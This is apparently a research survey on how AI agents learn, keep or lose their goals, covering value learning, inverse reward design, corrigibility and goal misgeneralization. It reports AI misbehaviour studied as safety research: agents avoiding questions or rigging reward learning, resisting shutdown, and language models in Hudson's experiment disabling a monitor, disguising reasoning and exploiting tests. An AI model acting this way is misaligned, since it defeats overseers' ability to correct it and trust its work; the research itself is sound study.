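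*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes to make such choices with meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to extend one's preferences. People may want the extension to be simple or consistent with their other values. If several possibilities remain, the paper proposes accepting them all and acting on a conservative mixture. This is easy for De Blanc's agent. It can stand still only at the ends, so pacing between the third and fourth places is the best it can do on every reading. If it could stand still anywhere, the best place to stand would depend on the reading, but pacing would still guarantee it an average of at least 0.5.

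Some ambiguities have no such convenient compromise. An exchange published with *Implications of automated ontology identification* concerns a machine that has to guard a diamond. If someone takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, it is unclear whether the result is the same diamond. One participant argues that nobody could guarantee that the machine will classify cases safely unless such questions have true answers. The other replies that not every case needs a true answer, and that the machine can leave this one open.

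The second position seems right, because some translations are clearly mistaken even if others are optional. It is a mistake to swap the genuine painting for the copy, or to dry the floorboards to please the ghosts. A machine can leave open whether the reassembled diamond still counts as the diamond, as long as it has some other way to keep the diamond safe. If every available plan involves taking the diamond apart, the machine, or somebody acting for it, has to decide what the goal now means.

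## Letting the agent learn its goal from evidence

When an agent's goal no longer determines what it should do, the agent could look for evidence of what its designers wanted. Dewey (2011) proposed such agents in *Learning What to Value* and called them value learners. Dewey argued that an agent that only maximizes rewards will often work against people, because maximizing its rewards is not what people want. A value learner starts without knowing its utility function, and its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. *Superintelligence 21* compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs, where you would act on your best guess and try to find out more.

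Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the rule formally. Given evidence *e*, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid e, a)\sum_{u} P(C_u \mid w)\,u(w)$$

Here *w* runs over possible worlds, *u* runs over candidate utility functions, and *C<sub>u</sub>* is the proposition that *u* is the correct one.

Suppose the parcel robot has just learned to tell intact parcels from crushed ones, and it considers two goals equally likely. If the recipient doesn't mind damage, every delivery is worth 10. If the recipient does mind, an intact parcel is worth 11 and a crushed one 1. Rough handling always crushes the parcel. Gentle handling keeps it intact but takes extra time, which reduces the value by 6. Rough handling is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and gentle handling 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 11 − 6 = 4.5, so the robot handles the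 parcel roughly. Then the recipient sends the crushed parcel back. The designers' rule assigns a return a probability of 90% if the recipient minds damage and 10% otherwise, so the probability that the recipient minds rises to 90%. Gentle handling is now worth 4.9 and rough handling 1.9, so the robot switches to gentle handling.

The robot has learned about its goal by ordinary conditioning, without any change to the starting odds or to the 90% and 10% figures linking evidence to goals. The inner sum in Armstrong's formula gives one number for each possible world, so it is itself a fixed utility function. A value learner is therefore an ordinary expected-utility maximizer whose fixed goal depends on facts it has not yet discovered.

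### A stated reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent treat this function as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations. In their example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function has no penalty for lava. A robot that took the function literally would drive through any lava in its way.

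Their method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that would lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,E[\,r^* \mid \tilde r, M\,]\big)$$

Here *r\** is the true reward, *r̃* is the one the designer wrote, and *M* is the training environment. The expectation is the true reward that a robot following *r̃* would earn in *M*, and *β* measures how good the designer is at choosing. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer *r\** from *r̃*.

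Suppose a path of 2 steps crosses unfamiliar terrain, a detour around it takes 6 steps, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The robot assigns a 10% probability to the terrain carrying a further penalty of 20 and a 90% probability to it carrying none. Alice's function has no penalty for the terrain. If her training maps contained no such terrain, a function with the penalty would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so its omission is no evidence against the penalty, and the probability stays at 10%.

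The missing penalty would be much stronger evidence that the terrain is harmless if a training map had offered this same choice of routes. If the terrain was harmful and Alice left the penalty out, the robot would take a route worth −22 to her instead of one worth −6. With *β* = 0.25 and only these two functions to choose from, she would leave the penalty out 1.8% of the time if the terrain was harmful and 73% of the time if it was harmless. Its absence would therefore lower the probability that the terrain is harmful from 10% to about 0.3%.

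### Planning with an uncertain reward

At 10%, the short path has an expected value of −2 − 0.1 × 20 = −4, compared with −6 for the detour. A robot that maximizes expected value therefore crosses the terrain, just as it would if it were certain that the terrain carried a penalty of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this discards the uncertainty the robot has computed. Their planner instead samples reward functions from the posterior and guards against the worst of them. It takes the detour because the short path could be worth −22, which is worse than −6. With 100 draws, a possibility with 10% probability is almost certain to be in the sample, while one with 0.3% probability appears only about a quarter of the time. The robot is therefore most cautious about things its designer never considered.

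A route's worst-case score depends on the reference point the designer chooses. Suppose we measure every route relative to the short path, which then scores 0 whatever the terrain. The detour scores −4 if the terrain is harmless and +16 if it is costly. Its worst case is now −4, so the same planner takes the short path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the robot's average behaviour in training.

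The tests of the method used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest tests, either the robot could recognize lava but its reward function did not include it, or two sensors that had always matched in training gave conflicting readings of the lava. In these tests, a robot using the method reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took its reward function literally often did not.

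In a harder test, the robot had no category for lava and saw each kind of terrain only as a pattern of 50 numbers. It still mostly avoided lava when the designer's reward was a simple function of those numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot that took its reward function literally did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer a reward function over the 50 numbers from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made both the function and its uncertainty harder to estimate.

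This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would go around an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, and suggest that it ask the designer. In the example, a robot that knew the terrain before choosing would average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−6) = −2.4. The designer's answer is therefore worth up to 1.6 steps, even to a robot that only maximizes expected value. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same inference, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system asks the user about the states it is most uncertain about.

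*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot combines these into a single estimate of the true reward. The method treats the designer's errors in different environments as independent, so if she overlooks the same thing every time, the robot will probably become too confident in its estimate.

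The prior must also give some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward, since conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero. The stated reward may carry information about the environment as well as the designer's wishes. For example, she may add a penalty for lava because she knows there is lava nearby. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) excludes this possibility by assuming that, given the true reward, the stated reward is independent of the environment.

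### Avoiding a question

So far, the robot has had no control over the evidence. A robot that can choose whether to ask a question may be able to influence which goal it ends up with. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

Suppose the parcel robot again starts from even odds that the recipient minds damage, but can find out for certain by asking before it handles the next parcel. If the recipient minds, the robot will be gentle, for a value of 11 − 6 = 5. If not, it will be rough, for a value of 10. The table shows three ways the robot might compare asking with not asking.

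| How the robot evaluates asking | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present mixture of goals | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| By the goal it will have learned, when either answer is equally likely | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| By the goal it will have learned, when it knows the recipient will object to damage | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The first row makes learning look harmful because of a simple mistake: the robot uses its present uncertainty to judge what it will do after it has learned more. Armstrong says this mistake is easy to make without realizing it and is partly present in Dewey's formulation. In the second row, the mistake is corrected and the robot chooses to ask.

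The problem in the third row is harder to fix. The robot can already predict the answer, but its rule counts only answers it has received. As long as it doesn't ask, it can keep treating the two goals as equally likely and handle parcels roughly. Armstrong's example is an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and can either bake one cake or kill three people. If it expects to hear that cakes are right, asking is worth 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, because the agent still gives killing a 50% chance of being right, so it doesn't ask and kills three people.

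Armstrong models his remedy on a property of Bayesian belief. A Bayesian agent cannot expect evidence to move a probability in a particular direction, because if it expected to become more confident, it would already be more confident. For goals, he requires that no action change the probability the agent expects to give to any candidate goal, a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics".

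That condition is still slightly too weak. Suppose the agent can produce either three of whichever is easier, cakes or deaths, or one of the harder, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If somebody tells it that the right option is whichever is harder, cakes and deaths remain equally likely to be right, but its expected utility falls from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not be told. The condition has to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as that cakes are easier. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

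### Learning that an agent can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that a process for learning goals ought to have. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the right goal and the agent can only discover them:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here *R* is a reward function, *h* is the agent's complete history and *μ* is a possible environment. A weaker property is that the process is unriggable, meaning the agent's choice of policy does not change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possibilities.

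Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking earns a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, and medicine earns 1 if medicine is. If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, the child will ask her, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable learning process, after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, will lead the agent to choose an option that is worse than another by the standards of every goal it might learn.

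If the parents' answers are independent and equally likely to be either career, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The child's choice of parent still affects the result when they disagree. This kind of influence can be dangerous. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals assigned to the two colours, so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

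One way to make any process uninfluenceable is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope if it were instead told to maximize the reward that somebody *would* have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

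Armstrong and colleagues tested this idea on a small grid where the mother was farther away than the father and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The "counterfactual" agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said. The table shows how much reward each agent's best policy earns by that standard.

| What the parents would say | Type of process | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
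| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Unriggable but influenceable | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, not known in advance | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother for an answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer counts. In the second, it avoids both parents and goes for the banker's money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and he gives the wrong answer half the time.

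The counterfactual agent does well partly because the experimenters defined its goal correctly in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, a designer has to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Those concepts are as vulnerable to a change of ontology as any other goal.

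### When the rule for learning goals is wrong

A value learner can correct its opinion of its goal but not the rule by which it forms that opinion, and that rule may also be wrong. Suppose the office has a policy against returning parcels that the parcel robot's designers didn't know about. The robot starts from even odds that the recipient minds crushed parcels. It crushes three, and none is returned. Its rule multiplies the odds that the recipient doesn't mind by nine for each parcel kept, so the odds reach 729 to 1. The recipient then complains in person. Even if the robot considers a complaint 19 times as likely from someone who minds as from someone who doesn't, it still puts the probability that the recipient doesn't mind at 97%, and it goes on crushing parcels.

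Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty about its goal may not be enough to make an agent let people shut it down, as designers might hope. The agent has a reason to defer while people know something about the goal that it doesn't. But it may prefer to learn what it can by observing them first, and after that its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer.

This is harmless if the rule was right and led the agent to the right goal, since people would then have nothing to correct. To guard against a wrong rule, the agent could be uncertain about the rule too. If the robot had given a 10% probability to the office never returning parcels, three missing returns would have been much weaker evidence, and the complaint would have changed its behaviour. This helps with mistakes the designers can imagine, but the agent still needs some fixed way to learn about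 rules, and that could be wrong as well.

The best reply seems to be that a rule for learning a goal can be easier to get right than the goal itself. "Find out whether the recipient minds damage" is correct both for recipients who mind and for those who don't, while a fixed utility for crushed parcels suits only some of them. The objection is right that something always stays fixed, but a fixed learning rule can correct many errors that a fixed goal can't. The learning rule doesn't protect against an error in the rule itself that makes the evidence look better and better.

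### Goals that accept updates

If designers can't guarantee the rule, they may want to be able to replace the goal themselves. Most goals give an agent a reason to prevent this, because it is less likely to achieve its present goal once it stops pursuing it. Armstrong's 2015 paper suggests compensating the agent for the change. When its goal switches from *u* to *v*, its utility becomes

$$v - E(v \mid \text{switch}) + E(u \mid \text{no switch})$$

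plus any constants from earlier switches. If the robot expects 10 under its old goal and 5 under the new one, it loses 5 and gains 10 at the switch, so it expects a total of 10 either way. It has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. Nor does it have a reason to look after the machinery for changing its goal, and it will sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

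Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different approach. A goal is corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes that arrive through designated channels. The transformation turns nearly any goal into a corrigible one in three steps:

1. The agent gets the ability to refuse an update at no cost, so it has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing one.
2. The agent predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused all updates. It receives that prediction as its reward as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it actually refuses, and it doesn't care about later rewards.
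3. It receives a small bonus for accepting updates.

In Hudson's example, a robot heading for a target must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables those requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, using the button subtracts 2, and the tile triggers a request half the time. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
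|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button and refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button and accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |
| Go straight and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. It gets the same bonus for being willing to accept an update whether or not one arrives, so it doesn't try to trigger requests. Hudson proves that the transformed goal performs as well as the original until somebody requests an update, if the original goal assigns no value to its own survival and changing the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions.

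Hudson also tested the idea on three language models with programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it found they meant to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat in about 90% of cases, as the original goal encouraged them to. Because the transformation was only an instruction in the prompt, the experiment shows that the models could follow a description of such a goal, but it is weaker evidence that training would give them one.

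The guarantee also requires designers to ensure that blocking an update by other means always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. To stop the agent from building helpers that resist correction, they must know which actions would create them. An agent that accepts every update can still do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. It also accepts bad updates as readily as good ones, and Hudson warns that whoever controls the designated channel could replace a goal that benefits everyone with one that serves only themselves.

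## Testing whether an agent adapted and kept its goal

After an unforeseen change, a designer needs to test separately whether the agent can still do its job and whether it is still trying to. The parcel robot's delivery times would get worse if it kept its goal of quick delivery but went on losing time among the pallets. They would also get worse if it learned exactly where the pallets are and used that knowledge to stay away from the office.

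### Measuring adaptation

To measure adaptation, a tester could run the robot in two copies of the building and put pallets in only one. The unchanged copy shows how much the robot would have slowed down anyway, for example because of a worn wheel. The tester should not tell the robot about the pallets, since discovering them is part of the task. At least one good route must also stay open, or learning could not help.

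One average over the whole test would hide important differences. Suppose the pallets raise the average trip of two robots from 3 minutes to 8. The first robot switches to the yard after 7 trips and averages 5 minutes from then on. The second takes 40 trips to change anything, but it learns to tell mornings from afternoons and then averages 3.8 minutes. The first robot has the lower total travel time for about 122 trips, and the second has the lower total after that. A tester should therefore report the initial drop, the speed of recovery and the final level separately.

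### Terminal agents whose strategies stop working

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built pairs of this kind for terminal agents, language models that work by typing commands into a computer. A successful run often depends on something the instructions never promised, such as permission to write to a certain folder. The changed version might make that folder read-only. The instructions and the program that grades the result stay the same, and the agent gets no warning.

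The language model GPT-5.5 did most of the construction. It solved the original tasks, listed the assumptions behind its solutions, and wrote changes that broke them. Singh and colleagues kept a changed task only if the original reference solution failed, a revised solution worked, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in at least one attempt. They also rejected tasks where GPT-5.5 had cheated. They gave seven models five attempts at each task. The table shows the results for the largest set of 140 pairs. The last column is calculated from the other two.

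| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 63% |

The average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on this set, from 63.6% to 37.6% on a second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. Skill at the original tasks predicted adaptation poorly. GPT-5.4-mini outperformed DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change but scored 12 points lower after it.

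Singh and colleagues measure adaptation by the difference between the two success rates, but this can mislead when a model starts from a low level. On the third set, Mistral-Large-3 lost about 14 points and Kimi-2.6 about 12, but Mistral had started at only 21.1%, so it lost two thirds of its successes while Kimi lost a sixth. The selection of tasks may also favour GPT-5.5, because it had solved every one of them.

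A changed task might be harder even for an agent that knows about the change. To check this, Singh and colleagues ran a third version in which the instructions told the agent about the change but not how to handle it. On average, agents recovered 72% of the lost performance in this version. The rest was lost to the difficulty of acting under the new conditions.

Most agents noticed that something was wrong. According to a GPT-5.5-based judge of the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized the change in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok diagnosed it in 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%. The weaker models more often repeated a command that had already failed. Allowing more reasoning before each action usually helped, but Kimi did worse on changed tasks at its highest reasoning setting than at its medium one.

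Singh and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to adapt. In some versions, the model had to label the purpose of each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. They then added rewards for certain patterns of these labels.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
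| The same tasks in original and changed forms | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| With labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |
| With a reward for exploration and completion | 67.0% | 38.8% | 58% |
| With a reward for recovery and verification | 69.6% | 38.0% | 55% |
| With a reward for diagnosed exploration | 53.9% | 25.1% | 47% |

Ordinary training made the model more skilled but no more adaptable, since it still kept only a fifth of its successes after a change. Practising on changed tasks and labelling its steps both helped a great deal. Rewarding the labelled steps added less than one point on changed tasks at best, or about one task in 140, and removed 13 points at worst. This may be because a model can label a step "diagnose" without finding the right diagnosis.

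These tests give no recovery curve, because each agent has to adapt within a single attempt. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measures recovery directly in a grid world where an agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick. It records success before the change, the immediate drop, the time to adapt, the final success rate, and the change in how long the task takes. For example, after a fence went up around the trees, the success rate of a learner that combined planning with trial and error fell by 41 percentage points and recovered in about 66,000 steps. The success rate of a learner without a planner fell to zero and took about 702,000 steps to recover. Their final success rates were almost the same, 95% and 92%, so measuring only final success would not have shown how much they differed in the initial drop and recovery time.

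The agents' ranking depended on how the environment changed. When the crafting table caught fire, the learner without a planner recovered in about 127,000 steps and the hybrid in 252,000. In another test, the hybrid never investigated a new chest that offered a shortcut, because it starts learning only after one of its actions fails.

### A goal and its correlates

Success at a task is weak evidence about an agent's goal, because the agent may be pursuing something that usually accompanies success. Suppose two reward functions, *R* and *R′*, give every training run *τ* the same total:

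$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau)$$

When two goals call for the same behavior during training, the agent gets the same feedback whichever one its designers intended. More training of the same kind therefore cannot make it prefer one to the other. Which goal it adopts depends on which is easier to learn, and testers can find out only in conditions where the two goals call for different behavior.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In testing, it could be anywhere the player could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran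 past the coin to the end of the level.

One rival explanation was that the agent had lost its skill in the new levels. Langosco and colleagues therefore defined goal misgeneralization as getting a low reward while behaving in a way that is better explained by pursuing some goal than by following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck, the probability was 6.7%.

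The second possibility was that the agent was heading for the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic, another part of the same system, estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest near the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. Even if we describe the critic's error as a false belief about where rewards come from, that belief wouldn't explain why the agent continued past the wall. A single network can evidently contain several substitutes for the intended goal.

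The coin still influenced the agent somewhat, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Langosco and colleagues also showed that an agent can keep an instrumental goal after the goal stops being useful. They trained an agent to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes where keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

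Later researchers repeated the CoinRun result and found ways to avoid the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin after it continued learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin had been moved. Both remedies depend on showing the agent levels where the coin is not at the end. A designer who has not noticed that the coin is always at the end would not know to include such levels.

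*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on both the intended goal and the suspected substitute. As a control, it also tests them in levels where the same actions serve both goals. An agent that does well in those levels, but elsewhere fails at the intended goal while scoring highly on the substitute, has probably kept its skill and learned the wrong goal.

### Teaching a language model false facts

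The same distinction matters when engineers change what a language model believes. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained the model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents for each false fact. To teach it that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, for example, they used documents such as news articles and textbooks that took the higher temperature for granted. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages because the model otherwise tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

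The researchers tested 24 false facts in three ways: whether the model used the fact in tasks that never mentioned it, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. Training on documents did well on all three tests unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge. Stating the fact in a prompt also affected the model's work, but the model often gave up the fact when another model argued against it. Directly editing the model's weights worked poorly.

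They also tested whether a detector could tell the false facts from real knowledge. They added 20 false facts and 20 true ones to a smaller model, so that the detector could not succeed merely by recognizing what the model had learned from invented documents. The detector still identified most of the false facts, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

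A model that writes a recipe for a 450 °F oven is doing what a helpful assistant with a false belief would do, so these results do not suggest that its goals changed. But Slocum and colleagues did not test the model's goals, and they studied isolated facts rather than beliefs about what is good. Their experiment shows that a belief can change an agent's behaviour in many tasks, and a tester could mistake those changes for a new goal.

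*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that could help distinguish changes in an agent's beliefs from changes in its goals. The method trains a model to believe whatever is stated in a marked part of its prompt. A tester could then change those statements without changing the weights, and check whether the model's choices between fully described outcomes also changed. These beliefs resist argument less well than beliefs from ordinary document training, and the comparison would be invalid if the model abandoned one partway through.

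### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Other experiments start by training a behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) put the original rates of misaligned answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They found a rate of 6.6% when they repeated the experiment on the open model. Control models, trained on safe answers to the same requests, showed almost no effect.

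The training method matters as much as the data. On a related model, Drake and Eberstadt found that 3.4% of answers were misaligned when they trained only a small set of added weights, and 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same examples. Rates this low are easy to miss, since a tester who sampled 50 answers from the first model would see no misaligned ones about 18% of the time. A technique called inoculation, in which the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour, reduced the rate from 4.75% to zero. A model can then learn to write flawed code on request without learning to be harmful in general.

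Some reported effects have simpler causes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. After risky training, as few as 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and it then resisted further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

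Rao and colleagues also found little sign of the effect on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests. This is some evidence against the view that the model has acquired a general goal of doing harm, since such a goal should make it more willing to comply. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the effect varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

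A single misalignment rate can also combine unrelated changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar rates can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed, and that some wrong answers may reflect lost knowledge instead of a new disposition. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The experimenters then adjusted the model's internal activity to favour honesty. Its honesty score rose to 79.4%, but it was still misaligned in 24.2% of cases, so dishonesty accounts for only part of the change.

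### A new role or a new goal

A language model learns from text written by many kinds of people and can imitate most of them. Narrow training might therefore change which character it plays. On this view, the model still continues a conversation as its character would, but the training has changed something like its belief about who that character is.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that could push the model towards misalignment. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening them made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and reversing the adjustment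 brought misaligned models close to normal.

But character doesn't explain everything. Drake and Eberstadt tried to keep a model away from the misaligned character while they trained it on bad medical advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while the same treatment in random directions caused no increase. Perhaps the model found another way to fit the bad advice that affected its other answers even more.

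In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared narrow harmful training with deliberate role-play. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, then tested them on false claims that the figure would have believed. They tested the harmfully trained models on false claims about subjects such as historical atrocities. A truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, estimated whether the model represented each claim as true. A score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

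| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play examples | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Narrow harmful training | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary role-play changed what the model said but had little effect on what it represented as true. Narrow harmful training changed both, so it differs from temporary role-play. The middle row suggests no sharp boundary between the two, since deep enough training in a character can start to change the model's beliefs too.

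These results show that training a behaviour can change beliefs, but they don't settle whether goals changed too. Some of the claims that shifted most are endorsements of people who committed atrocities, and accepting such a claim is partly a value judgement. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. The evidence seems to fit a lasting change of role, along with some of the new role's beliefs, better than a new goal of doing harm. The difference matters much less to someone who follows the model's medical advice, since the advice could harm them in either case, than to an engineer trying to repair the model, who might restore the old role with far less training than it would take to teach a new goal.

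### Drift during a long task

An agent may also depart from its assigned goal without any training. Suppose a language model schedules the parcel robot's trips and has instructions to minimize delivery time. Over several hundred trips, staff keep complaining about noise in the corridor, and the scheduler gradually shifts from fast routes to quiet ones. Its weights have not changed, so the cause must be in its instructions or its record of events.

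The scheduler may have lost the original instruction as the record grew long. It may have concluded from the complaints that its employers now want quiet, which would be a reasonable change of belief about its assignment. Or it may have started picking quiet routes for some practical reason and continued out of habit, like the agent that kept collecting keys.

A tester can separate some of these explanations by running a second scheduler for just as long, but replacing the complaints with neutral messages. If the second scheduler also drifts, length alone is probably responsible. The tester can also repeat the original instruction at the end, or give a fresh copy of the scheduler the same late situation without the long record. If repeating the instruction restores fast routes, the scheduler had probably lost track of it. If the tester says that speed still matters more than noise and the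 scheduler keeps choosing quiet routes, it is less likely to have misunderstood the assignment. The terminal-agent study does not cover such cases, and Singh and colleagues caution that their short tests do not show that agents adapt reliably in very long tasks.

### Telling a changed belief from a changed goal

Together, the controls in these experiments suggest a procedure for an agent whose behaviour has changed:

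1. Test the agent on its old tasks under the old conditions. If it now fails at them, it may have lost an ability.
2. Create situations where the old goal and its likely substitutes recommend different actions, such as a level with the coin in the middle.
3. Give the agent the true facts from a source it has reason to trust. If it returns to what the old goal recommends, a false belief was probably responsible.
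4. Offer it choices between fully described outcomes, so that its beliefs about the world make little difference.
5. Keep the facts the same, and vary its instructions and what it is told about its role. If this restores the old choices, the agent probably had a different view of its assignment.

If the agent can still do its old tasks but its choices remain different through the last three steps, the best explanation is that its goal changed.

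The procedure can distinguish the two parcel robots that made identical choices, one because it believed that pallets blocked 60% of trips and the other because it cared more about minutes spent blocked. If both received a trusted message that the true rate is 10%, the first would return to the corridor and the second would stay in the yard. The fourth step alone would not distinguish them, since both prefer shorter trips whether or not the corridor is blocked, but it would identify a robot that cares only about arriving within 6 minutes.

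The third step is inconclusive if the agent doesn't believe the message. A robot that still expected pallets on 60% of trips would stay in the yard, just like the robot with the changed goal. This could easily happen with a language model. Some of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents argued back when another model tried to correct them, and cited details from the documents.

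The procedure also can't distinguish a changed goal from a role that the agent keeps under every instruction the tester tries, or rule out a substitute goal that nobody has thought to separate from the intended one. If the agent has revised its ontology, the fourth step may fail because "the parcel arrives" may no longer describe the same outcome to the agent.
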